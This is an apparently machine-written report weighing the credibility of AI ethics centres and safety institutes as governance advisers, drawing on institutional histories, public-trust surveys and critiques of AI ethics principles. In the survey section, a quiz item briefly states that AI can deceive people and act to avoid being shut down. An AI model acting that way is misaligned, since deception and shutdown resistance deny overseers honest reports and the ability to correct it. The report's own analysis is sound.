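# Are AI safety institutes and university AI ethics centres credible advisers on AI governance?

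## What the centres are and what makes an adviser credible

AI ethics centres and AI safety institutes research the effects and dangers of artificial intelligence and advise governments, companies and the public on how to govern it. An AI ethics centre is a university unit that works on the moral, legal and social questions AI raises, such as whether an employer may let software reject job applicants or who is responsible when a driverless car crashes. An AI safety institute, which can be academic, non-profit or governmental, studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In this report, "centre" means either kind of organisation where the difference between them does not matter.

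These bodies give governance advice, meaning recommendations on the laws, standards, institutions or company rules that should apply to AI. Surveys tend to place university researchers among the more trusted voices on AI, but critics say the centres produce little of practical use, depend on funders with a stake in the outcome, or know too little about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). A criticism can be true of one centre but not another, because they have different host institutions, funders and outputs.

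### Four kinds of body

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is a fairly pure example of the university ethics centre. It is part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the faculty's *Institute for Ethics in AI*, the university announced it in June 2019, after a donation from the American financier Stephen A. Schwarzman, and launched it in February 2021. Its model is medical ethics, a field that philosophers helped to build a generation ago, and its staff aim to do the same for AI ethics, according to the institute's *About the Institute*. They publish academic papers, white papers and blogs, hold events for officials and executives, and write some open-source software.

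Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is a much broader organisation. It opened in March 2019 and draws on all seven of the university's schools, according to Stanford HAI's *About*. HAI joined forces with the Stanford AI Lab in 2025 and merged with Stanford Data Science in 2026, so ethics is now one part of its work, alongside building models and applying AI to scientific discovery. Its best-known products include measurements such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which HAI researchers created in 2023 to score AI developers on how much they disclose. Companies can pay to become affiliates, and the consultancy Accenture became the programme's founding member in 2022.

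The safety institutes outside government started a little earlier. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic safety institute at the University of California, Berkeley, opened on 29 August 2016, the date of its launch announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to support the launch, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). In *Progress Report*, CHAI's faculty director, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023), described a group embedded in Berkeley's AI research lab and funded by gifts from donors who share its aims. Most of its output is technical. CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, and one project found a simple strategy that beat superhuman Go programs, though no human player would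 fall for it.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a safety institute that works on policy. Allan Dafoe, then an Oxford professor, founded it in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, though GovAI dates its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016. It became an independent non-profit in 2021, three years before Oxford closed the institute. Its researchers concentrate on security threats from general-purpose AI, and they study regulation, international agreements and control over computing power. GovAI also trains people, and its former staff and fellows have gone to governments and to the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, which also funded CHAI's launch, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

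National research institutes sit between the university and the state. Britain's, the Alan Turing Institute, was created in 2015 by five universities and a public research council for data science. It added AI to its remit in 2017 on a government recommendation, according to its own profile, The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*. It is legally a charity. Its public funder, UKRI, expects it to advise government, industry and civil society, and UKRI's *The Alan Turing Institute* promises them "independent, impartial, and trusted advice". Ethics has only ever been part of its work, and probably a shrinking part. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, a job advertisement of October 2026, lists the current missions as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research.

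The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government testing body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers formed it from an earlier taskforce and launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025, explaining in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that its staff work on dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons and do not rule on bias or free speech. The institute's *About* page gives a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government pledged £120 million more, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

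AISI's staff test leading models before the public can use them, which few academics can do. That access depends on voluntary agreements with the developers and has looked insecure. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review was complete. The following month, a minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A body like this is useful mainly as a comparison with universities. It has money and access that they lack, but it is part of the government it advises, so it cannot be as independent of ministers as a university can.

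### How the advice travels

Some advice goes on the public record. Legislators invite researchers to testify. Christoph Winter, director of the non-profit Institute for Law & AI, appeared before the European Parliament in 2025, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. Governments also commission reports. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In his renaming statement, Kyle cited the 2025 edition's warning that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Governments also consult on draft rules and questions, and centres respond in writing. Researchers also submit briefs to courts. Jonathan Stray, a CHAI scientist, co-wrote one to the US Supreme Court on social media algorithms, and it came up in oral argument.

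Researchers also give advice from inside institutions. Some sit on expert panels, as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford HAI did in 2023 on the United Nations Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Winter held a legal advisory role at the European AI Office while it drew up its code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. A secondment goes further by lending a researcher to another organisation for a time. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo* (2020) describes a similar arrangement, in which the Turing Institute appointed an Oxford scholar in May 2020 as an ethics fellow linked to the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

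Much of the advice is given in conversation. Russell's diary for the first half of 2023 includes a Foreign Office consultation on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), a meeting at 10 Downing Street, sessions with the staff of three US senators and a meeting with a Singaporean minister. According to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI*, Michael Parker, a member of the Oxford institute's steering group, advised the National Health Service on the ethics of its Covid-19 contact-tracing app in June 2020, before the institute formally launched. As well as advising, Stanford HAI has run a boot camp on AI for members of Congress since 2022, and it developed training for federal employees with the White House in 2023.

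Advisers can also comment publicly without being invited. When British ministers announced new AI safeguards in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a non-profit research body, objected that the plan contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Public comment can also criticise the public. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the Oxford institute's interim director, Edward Harcourt, mocked ethics washing (using the appearance of ethical concern to win approval or avoid regulation without changing conduct) and then argued that people who blame AI for bad values are often excusing their own.

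These channels differ in who picks the adviser, which affects what the advice can do. Anyone may answer a consultation or write an article, but the people receiving the advice decide who gets a panel seat or a private meeting, and they can stop asking. The philosophers Lily Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, discuss a British case from 2023, when the government disbanded its data ethics advisory board. Members had anonymously told a reporter that officials did not receive the board's work well, and the department said it would rather pick advisers from a pool of outside people as needed. Frank and Klincewicz call this "ethics shopping", choosing whichever expert suits a goal already fixed, though they admit that they lack the details of the decision. The change may have been innocent, since a pool lets officials match the expert to the question. But it also lets them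 avoid an awkward adviser by never calling, whereas a standing board can keep giving unwelcome advice until someone disbands it.

### Competence, honesty and belief in both

An adviser is credible when she is competent and honest. She is competent if she knows enough about the question to improve on what her listeners would have concluded without her. She is honest if she says what she believes and discloses any doubts and interests that her listeners would want to know about. An adviser may have only one of these qualities, like a well-informed lobbyist who is dishonest or a sincere amateur who knows too little to help.

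Competence is always specific to a question, and governance advice tends to mix several. Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict a model that can help people break into computer networks. It needs to know how much the model really helps, whether the likely harm outweighs the benefits a restriction would remove, and whether the restriction would work in practice. A tester at AISI, a moral philosopher at Oxford and a regulatory lawyer could each be excellent on one of these questions and no better than a layperson on the others.

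Frank and Klincewicz argue that AI ethics should be done by people who have doctoral-level training in moral philosophy and a record of publishing in the field, and who also know enough about AI itself, which they concede is hard for a philosopher to learn. They acknowledge that this rule could exclude people harmed by AI systems, who often know things about those systems that no philosopher does. The rule seems too narrow for governance advice in general, much of which depends on law or engineering, but it does give outsiders credentials they can check.

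Outsiders need such checks because they usually cannot judge the expertise directly. People tend to confuse perceived credibility with warranted credibility. Perceived credibility is how far people believe an adviser is competent and honest, which a survey can measure. Warranted credibility is how far the adviser's competence, honesty and record justify that belief. Assessing it requires examining the adviser, using evidence beyond the adviser's own account. For example, Russell's *Progress Report* credits him with an "instrumental" part in getting recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. That may be right, but it is CHAI's description of its own director's influence, and in May 2023 the Act was still a draft.

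An adviser can deserve to be believed and still give advice that isn't useful. Suppose a hospital regulator is deciding whether to approve an AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A respected ethics professor advises that the system must be fair, transparent and accountable. The regulator rightly believes her, but her advice doesn't help it decide. An engineer at a rival company then writes to say that the system misses heart attacks in women under fifty. The finding is correct and would have settled the matter, but the regulator suspects a sales tactic and files the letter away.

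Credibility also differs from three other terms used in the dispute. One is independence, which means that no interested party can reward or punish an adviser for their conclusions. Independence is a reason to expect honesty but doesn't guarantee it, and an adviser who lacks it may still be honest. For example, Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor and faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* that universities are the natural gathering place for moral debate about AI. The interview discloses that she also consults on AI ethics for Fortune 500 companies. Readers can take this into account, but it doesn't refute her argument.

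Neutrality means not taking sides, and an adviser can be honest without it. Russell signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and he defended it in interviews around the world. He was not neutral, but he was open about his view. Influence is the power to change what others decide, and a bad adviser can have more of it than a good one.

### Whose opinion counts

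Perceived credibility also depends on who is doing the perceiving. At least five audiences form opinions of these centres, and they see different things.

The public mostly hears about the centres through the news, if at all. Few people are likely to have an opinion of GovAI or CHAI specifically, so when they tell a pollster that they trust university researchers, they are probably judging a profession, whereas officials deal with particular advisers and the documents they receive from them. Officials want something they can use by a deadline, and they can lose patience with an adviser who is well regarded elsewhere, as the British data ethics board found.

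AI developers know the systems from the inside and can quickly see when an outsider has misunderstood one. Their opinion of the centres shows partly in their actions, such as hiring from GovAI and letting AISI examine models before release. But neither action is clear evidence of respect. A company may hire a critic for her contacts, or give a government institute access to its models because refusing would make legislation more likely.

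Other academics judge a centre by its methods and publications, and they may think little of a policy paper that ministers found very helpful. A philosopher and a machine-learning researcher may also disagree about what counts as a good result, which is a difficulty for centres that employ both.

The centres also need funders to survive. Private donors can give because they share a centre's aims, as CHAI's do, and may ask for little proof beyond continued work on those aims, but a public funder has to answer to taxpayers. The Turing Institute faced several years of heavy criticism before a midterm review in November 2026 found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

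## What surveys show about public trust in university AI researchers

Most of the evidence that the public trusts university researchers on AI comes from a few surveys taken since 2018, nearly all of them American. In surveys that ask people to rate universities alongside other institutions, universities rank at or near the top. How much people trust them is less clear, partly because the pollsters asked about different things.

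Trusting someone "on AI" can mean trusting them to advise on it, develop it, use it, operate the most powerful systems, or decide what others may do with it. People often trust someone in one of these roles but not in another. A centre that gives governance advice mainly needs people to trust it as an adviser, and only one of the surveys asked about that directly.

### Trust to advise

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It asked whom they trusted most "for guidance on AI safety". University AI researchers came first in the firm's list of trusted sources, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody.

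The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the poll, reported a headline figure of 69% in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). That figure combines university researchers, non-profit researchers and international bodies, so the share for university researchers alone can't be higher and is probably a good deal lower.

The poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, also has a stake in the answer, because it is a non-profit that campaigns on AI. It published the 2023 pause letter that Russell signed, and it described this poll as "a clear mandate for policymakers" to be cautious. Its staff would fall under the non-profit heading in the 69%. The questionnaire could also have affected the result. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and rated a list of dangers that included human extinction. If the question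 about guidance came afterwards, as the order of the published slides suggests, thinking about those dangers might well have made respondents favour independent researchers over company engineers. Measuring that effect would require a second group who skipped the descriptions.

Bryson Gillette sorted people by their scores on a 16-item quiz about what AI can already do. Low scorers trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers and AI company staff equally, so better-informed people seemed to distinguish more sharply between universities and companies. Among the 24% who scored highest, 26% trusted nobody for guidance, compared with 35% of people who had never used AI. However, people earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, which are among the sponsor's own concerns. Some high scorers may therefore have done well partly because they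 were already worried.

A more useful finding for the centres is that university researchers were among the most trusted sources on both sides of the poll's main divide. About 56% of adults wanted expert-level AI stopped, or at least delayed until someone shows it is safe, while 17% were content for development to continue. The agreement on whom to trust is limited, because the larger group was also the most likely to trust nobody.

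People can trust AI researchers and still disagree with them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a Pew Research Center comparison of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed in 2024. Pew found that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, against 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Few in either group expected a positive effect on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public). Pew counted as experts people who had written or presented work at AI conferences, including company scientists as well as academics, but many Americans who say they trust university AI researchers might still be surprised by what those researchers would tell them.

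The kind of advice people want also matters. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 and asked how future public debate on AI policy should divide its attention. Respondents gave 57% to science and 42% to the public's values. This seems slightly better for a technical safety institute than for an ethics centre, though 42% is still a large share. A philosopher can help the public clarify its values but has no special authority to supply them.

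### Trust to develop and use AI

By far the largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. On a five-point scale, 48,340 people in 47 countries rated their confidence in various bodies "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". The table gives the share who chose "high" or "very high", the top two points.

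| Body | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 50% | 58% |
| Healthcare institutions | 41% | 47% |
| Big technology companies | 30% | 55% |
| Government | 26% | 39% |
| Commercial organisations | 23% | 39% |

Universities are the most trusted in both advanced and emerging economies. They lead the big technology companies by 20 points in advanced economies, but by only three in emerging economies, where confidence in everyone is higher. A university researcher therefore has a real advantage in public trust over a company in advanced economies, but is one of several sources that people are inclined to believe in emerging economies.

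The sample makes the second column less reliable. Stanford HAI warns that such online surveys can over-represent younger, urban and educated people in emerging economies, and that respondents in Nigeria were much more urban and educated than Nigerians overall. People who have been to university may well think better of universities. The Melbourne researchers note, however, that the differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education.

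People who trusted AI systems more also tended to have more confidence in these bodies, with a correlation of 0.54 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Someone who likes AI may express confidence in most of the organisations that handle it, so the survey question partly measures attitudes to the technology. A centre that spends its time warning about AI may therefore be trusted less than the survey suggests.

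The University of Melbourne and KPMG describe the result more favourably than it appears in the table, grouping universities with healthcare and reporting "moderate to high confidence" of between 78% and 88%. Including moderate answers makes approval look almost unanimous, when half of people in advanced economies did not report high confidence in universities. The university that ran the study also suggests that companies and governments collaborate more with universities on developing AI. The chart shows the full distribution, so readers can choose their own cut-off.

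Morning Consult, a commercial pollster with no obvious interest in universities, found a similar ranking but much lower trust. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results of its survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026. Respondents said whether they could trust each of a list of people and organisations to use AI responsibly. The score is the share who said yes minus the share who said no. Schools and universities scored −3, so slightly more people distrusted them than trusted them. That was still the second-best score for any type of institution, just behind healthcare providers at −1. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends scored above zero.

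The two results are largely compatible. Someone with lukewarm feelings about universities can tick "moderate confidence" on the Melbourne scale, but must choose a side or decline to answer when the options are trust and distrust. Laughlin's category also combines research universities with primary schools, and "use AI responsibly" may make respondents think of a teacher marking homework with a chatbot. The −3 is therefore weak evidence of how the public views people who study AI policy.

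The oldest figure comes from a survey by researchers in the field. YouGov interviewed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, and GovAI (2019) published the results while it was still part of Oxford. Each person rated their confidence in five institutions, drawn at random from a list of 15, "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, 666 people rated university researchers: 14% had a great deal of confidence, 36% a fair amount, 22% not too much and 13% none, while 15% didn't know.

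The 2019 report noted that university researchers were the only group in which a majority of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence. The top two answers add up to only 50.15%, however, and with 666 respondents the margin of error is nearly four points either way, so the US military's 49.35% is a statistical tie. Technology companies scored 44%, and non-profit AI organisations, with OpenAI as the example, scored 40%.

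In 2018, American universities led technology companies in public trust by about six points. Six years later, the Melbourne survey found a 20-point lead across advanced economies. The two surveys used different scales, wording and countries, so comparing them can't establish that companies have lost public trust since ChatGPT appeared, though they may have. Zhang and Dafoe explained their ranking by suggesting that people were repeating their general views of public institutions. A 2016 Pew survey had found that a large majority of Americans were confident that scientists and the military would act in the public interest, while far fewer were confident that elected officials would. If Zhang and Dafoe are right, trust in university AI researchers reflects the reputation of scientists as a whole.

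### AI scientists compared with other scientists

That reputation may not fully extend to AI scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They used data from 2023 to 2025 from a national probability panel, a group recruited by random sampling to represent the whole country.

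Walter and colleagues asked people whether scientists were credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they corrected their own mistakes, and whether their work brought benefits. On the five factors combined, people rated AI scientists lowest of the three groups, below even climate scientists, whose work has been a target of partisan attack for decades.

Nearly all of that gap came from one part of the prudence factor, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Credibility and lack of bias, the two of the five factors closest to competence and honesty, did not drive the difference. Someone can think a scientist is competent and honest and still fear what her work will lead to. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* also considers whether people were simply wary of something new, but reports that opinions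 did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became much more common in daily life.

Later results fit this explanation. Eom and colleagues found that 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. They also grouped people by their attitude to science as an institution, including how far they thought scientists should take part in public decisions. Of the people most favourable to science, 48% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53% of the least favourable, so respect for scientists seems to do little to reduce concern about AI.

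How much this matters to the centres depends on whom people picture when they hear "AI scientist". Most people probably think of whoever built ChatGPT. They might not be suspicious of researchers at safety institutes, who study the unintended consequences that worry the public, or they might distrust them too because they work in the same field. Walter and colleagues did not separate university scientists from company scientists, or people who build AI from people who study its harms.

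In the same study, political ideology and media habits predicted people's views of climate science and of science in general much better than their views of AI, which is better news for advisers who need both parties to listen. Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". More recent surveys suggest that this may be changing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Laughlin reports the widest partisan gap in trust in AI brands that Morning Consult has recorded, with Republicans more trusting. Neither survey asked about scientists, but if regulation becomes a partisan cause, a centre that recommends it will find it harder to appear impartial.

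### Trust to operate AI and to decide about it

Most surveys that asked who should be in charge of AI did not offer universities as an option. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the non-profit research organisation RAND. Their question about the arrival of more capable systems was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

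"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, and point out that more than half of those who chose a substantive option picked one of the two partnerships. That reading is reasonable, but others are possible. Some people may have meant that they trusted nobody to run such systems, much as one in five trusted nobody for guidance in the Bryson Gillette poll. Others may have preferred a body that wasn't offered. Respondents who wanted universities to run advanced AI could not say so, except perhaps by choosing a partnership that they hoped would include universities. Most of the same respondents did want advanced AI monitored, since 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10.

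Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey had the same gap. They asked about developing AI and also whom people trusted to "manage the development and use of AI", but they left university researchers off the list for the second question. The highest scores on that question were 42% for technology companies, 39% for the Partnership on AI (an association of companies, academics and civil society groups), and 38% for non-governmental scientific organisations. GovAI also cites a 2018 poll in which half of Americans, when asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, said they didn't know or refused to answer.

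Bryson Gillette came closest to testing whether the public wants scientists to hold power over AI, by asking who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations ranked first, national regulators a close second and independent scientific organisations third, ahead of the companies developing the technology. About half of adults favoured one of the two types of scientific organisation. Some people might count a university centre as an independent scientific organisation, though others would think of something more like a national academy.

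People don't seem to need high trust in an institution to want it to decide. In February and March 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 Americans whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Of these, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure. Yet the federal government had the worst score of any institution in Laughlin's figures, and Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Annenberg's respondents could choose only between the two levels of government, which must account for some of this. But many people evidently think regulation is the government's job, however badly they expect it to be done. By the same logic, a centre's good reputation doesn't give it a public mandate to set the rules.

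Testing AI falls somewhere between advising and deciding, and it is the main work of a governmental institute like AISI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US non-profit, found that majorities of Americans favour independent expert testing. In the Melbourne study, 74% said that assurance by an independent third party would make them more willing to trust an AI system. This was the least popular of eight safeguards; the right to keep one's data out of the system drew 86%. Neither survey established whom people would accept as an independent expert.

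The next table sets out what each survey asked people to judge and where universities came.

| Survey | What people judged | Result for universities |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, US, 2025 | Guidance on AI safety | First among trusted sources |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries | Developing and using AI | First, with high confidence from 50% (advanced economies) and 58% (emerging) |
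| GovAI, US, 2018 | Developing AI | 50%, level with the military |
| Laughlin, US, 2026 | Using AI responsibly | −3, second among institutions (schools included) |
| Walter and colleagues, US, 2023–2025 | Qualities of AI scientists and their work | No separate result; AI scientists rated below climate scientists |
| Sargent and colleagues, US, 2025 | Managing and operating advanced AI | Not on the list |

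Several of the organisations that produced this evidence stood to gain from results that favoured universities. Universities ran the Melbourne, Annenberg and Wisconsin surveys, an Oxford centre that advises on AI governance ran the 2018 survey, and a campaign group paid for the only poll on advice. Their interest shows mostly in how they presented the results, as with the pooled 69% and the decision to count moderate confidence. It doesn't seem to explain why universities ranked highly, since Morning Consult also put them near the top and the Annenberg researchers published a result that was unwelcome to AI scientists. It is fairly safe to say that Americans trust universities on AI more than they trust companies or the federal government. Whether most of them trust universities depends heavily on how the question is worded.

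### No survey names a centre

None of these surveys asked about a particular university ethics centre or safety institute. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey came closest. It named the Partnership on AI, and used OpenAI and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (a scientific society) as examples of wider categories. Zhang and Dafoe expected these names to mean little to most people, so they added short explanations that respondents could open on screen. Even with these explanations, between 19% and 23% answered "I don't know", compared with 15% for university researchers, according to GovAI.

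Laughlin found that in March and April 2026, 73% of Americans didn't know or had no opinion when asked whether they trusted Anthropic, despite constant news coverage of the company. University centres such as Berkeley's CHAI and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI are less well known, so most answers to a poll about them would be guesses based on the name. The university's reputation would probably affect those answers more than anything the centre had published.

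Because pollsters asked once about a broad category, the surveys can't show whether the public trusts one centre more than another, or a philosopher more than an engineer. They also can't show how trust would change if people learned more. Somebody who trusts "AI researchers at universities" might reconsider after learning that a technology investor had paid for the researcher's post, or might not care. To find out, a pollster would have to give randomly assigned groups descriptions of the same centre that differ only in the funder, then compare their answers. Researchers have run similar experiments on whether scientists lose trust by advocating policies.

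Polls of the public can measure only perceived credibility, because the public rarely learns whether a centre's earlier predictions came true or whether its staff understood the systems they wrote about. Officials who have worked with a centre may know, but none of these surveys sampled them.

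## The criticism that ethics work does not change practice

Critics of AI ethics argue that the centres usually have little practical value, even when people trust them. They say the centres mainly produce principles and commentary, which do not change what developers build or what officials decide.

Hardly anyone states the argument this directly. Most critics criticize AI ethics as a whole, including much material from companies and governments, and leave readers to apply the criticism to universities.

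### Munn's "The uselessness of AI ethics"

Luke Munn, a media scholar based in New Zealand, argued in his 2022 paper "The uselessness of AI ethics" that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless. He pointed to more than 80 lists of such principles from governments, companies, research groups, professional societies and the Vatican.

Munn calls AI ethics principles meaningless because words such as "fairness" and "privacy" have many definitions, some of which conflict. Nobody objects to a principle that contains such words, but it gives no guidance on what to do. In an interview in Hendrix (2022), *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, Munn added that the vagueness suits companies, because they can interpret the words to fit whatever they already planned.

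Munn calls the principles "isolated" because they have little contact with the people who make AI. Computer science courses often leave ethics to the end, if there is time, and graduates then join an industry that prizes speed and that Munn considers notorious for sexual harassment and racism. Adopting principles doesn't change a company's staff or deadlines, so Munn sees harmful products as a predictable result of how the industry works. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives similar reasons why software developers pay little attention to AI ethics, including that its research is mostly philosophical and that standard computing degrees don't teach it.

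The principles are toothless because nobody pays a penalty for breaking them.

Munn's main alternative is what he calls AI justice. Under this approach, a company would ask who is on its team, whose knowledge its data reflects and which communities its product could hurt, and it would consult those communities before release. He also wants less talk of broad values and more work on accountability, accuracy and auditing. He thinks legislators should turn the principles into rules backed by fines. He cites a Chinese rule against using algorithms to charge people different prices as one that a programmer can implement and a regulator can enforce. He doubts that one set of values can serve the whole world, and has studied the tests that Māori communities use to decide whether a technology is legitimate. He also wants students to have a broader education, so that more people can work across engineering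 and the social sciences.

Much of this is still AI ethics. For instance, Munn says engineers should agree on what "transparency" requires of them in a particular kind of system, and an ethics centre could reasonably help them do so. When the interviewer asked whether it was fruitless for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, to have a code of ethics, Munn said no and called such a code a good starting point. His actual position, that principles are not enough, is much easier to defend than the claim in his title.

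Many guidelines already recommend the audits, bias checks and consultation with affected groups that Munn proposes, as defenders of guidelines have pointed out. This doesn't help their case much, because a company can ignore a guideline on consultation as easily as one on fairness.

There is a better answer to the charge that ethics guidelines are meaningless. Some guidelines include dozens of specific requirements as well as values. A requirement can be useful without telling an engineer how to build anything, as long as someone who is not an ethicist can tell whether the developer has met it. Where people disagree about a concept such as privacy, a guideline can use the definition in existing law or the strictest one in use. Where values conflict, it can require the developer to choose between them and publish the choice.

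Fairness shows why that last option matters. Suppose a bank's software flags loan applicants who are likely to default. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. The software flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged would default, so the flags are equally accurate. But the software has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 reliable payers in the first group (40%) and 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). A reliable payer in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. While default rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the bank can't equalise both the accuracy of the flags and the share of reliable payers wrongly flagged. Telling the bank to "be fair" doesn't help it with this problem. It is more useful to tell the bank to decide which kind of error it will equalise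 and publish its reasons, and an outsider can check whether it has done so.

So guidelines need not be vague, though many are. The reply does not answer the other two charges, since a precise requirement can still be isolated and toothless.

### The comparison with medicine

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI takes medical ethics as its model. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many had settled on a set that closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that the medical model might not transfer, because such principles work in medicine under conditions that AI development lacks.

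Doctors share the aim of serving the patient's health and owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers in private companies have no equivalent to the patient. Their employers' duty is to shareholders, and the people their systems affect may want something quite different from what customers want.

The medical profession also has a long history of revising its ethics in response to its own abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects in the United States. The American Medical Association's 1847 code was a paternalistic document about professional conduct, and later versions gave much more weight to patients' choices. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of what a good developer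 does.

Principles are also hard to turn into decisions. Hospitals have ethics committees, accreditation and precedents, and clinicians rarely reason directly from the four principles of medical ethics. They follow policies that others have worked out with those principles in mind. AI companies have few tested methods of this kind, and the ones academics have designed take time and money that a commercial team may not want to spend.

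Finally, a negligent doctor can lose her licence. The ACM can expel a programmer, who can then carry on programming.

Mittelstadt's argument is mostly about the institutions missing around the principles, so it applies to a centre that only publishes a list, not to one that works on those institutions. His recommendations are for the second kind of work. He asks initiatives to say how they expect to have an effect, and calls for case studies inside companies, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and scrutiny of business models as well as individual conduct. He also warns against treating moral disagreement as a design flaw that engineers can fix. When he wrote this, he held posts at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and the Turing helped fund the work, so one of the most careful critiques of AI principles came from the kind of institution the critics have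 in mind.

### The 2026 versions

More recent critics are harsher. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, a post on a University of Southampton blog, calls the field a "cottage industry" and attributes its growth to incentives. O'Hara says that ethicists like advisory committees because they may get to sit on them, and that technology companies may like ethical codes that raise costs for smaller competitors.

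O'Hara, an emeritus fellow at the university, sorts the field's concerns by whether they deserve an AI developer's ethical attention. He dismisses existential risk as a non-problem for lack of evidence, a view that would make much of the safety institutes' work unnecessary. He is nearly as dismissive of theories that tie AI to capitalism and racism. He thinks that ethicists frame bias and job losses badly, and that carbon emissions and inequality are too broad for rules about AI to solve. The problems he considers real include cybersecurity, intellectual property, autonomous weapons, and false or offensive output that contaminates the training data of later models.

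O'Hara's treatment of privacy shows the limits of the approach. He says that if a company trains a model on personal data illegally, the law already deals with it, and if the company does so legally, calling it unethical is a weak ground for action. That may be good advice for a developer, but it doesn't help an official who is deciding what the law should be, and officials are the main audience for governance advice. O'Hara still ends by recommending some of the literature on virtue and on responsible AI, because he thinks a conscientious developer will usually avoid doing wrong.

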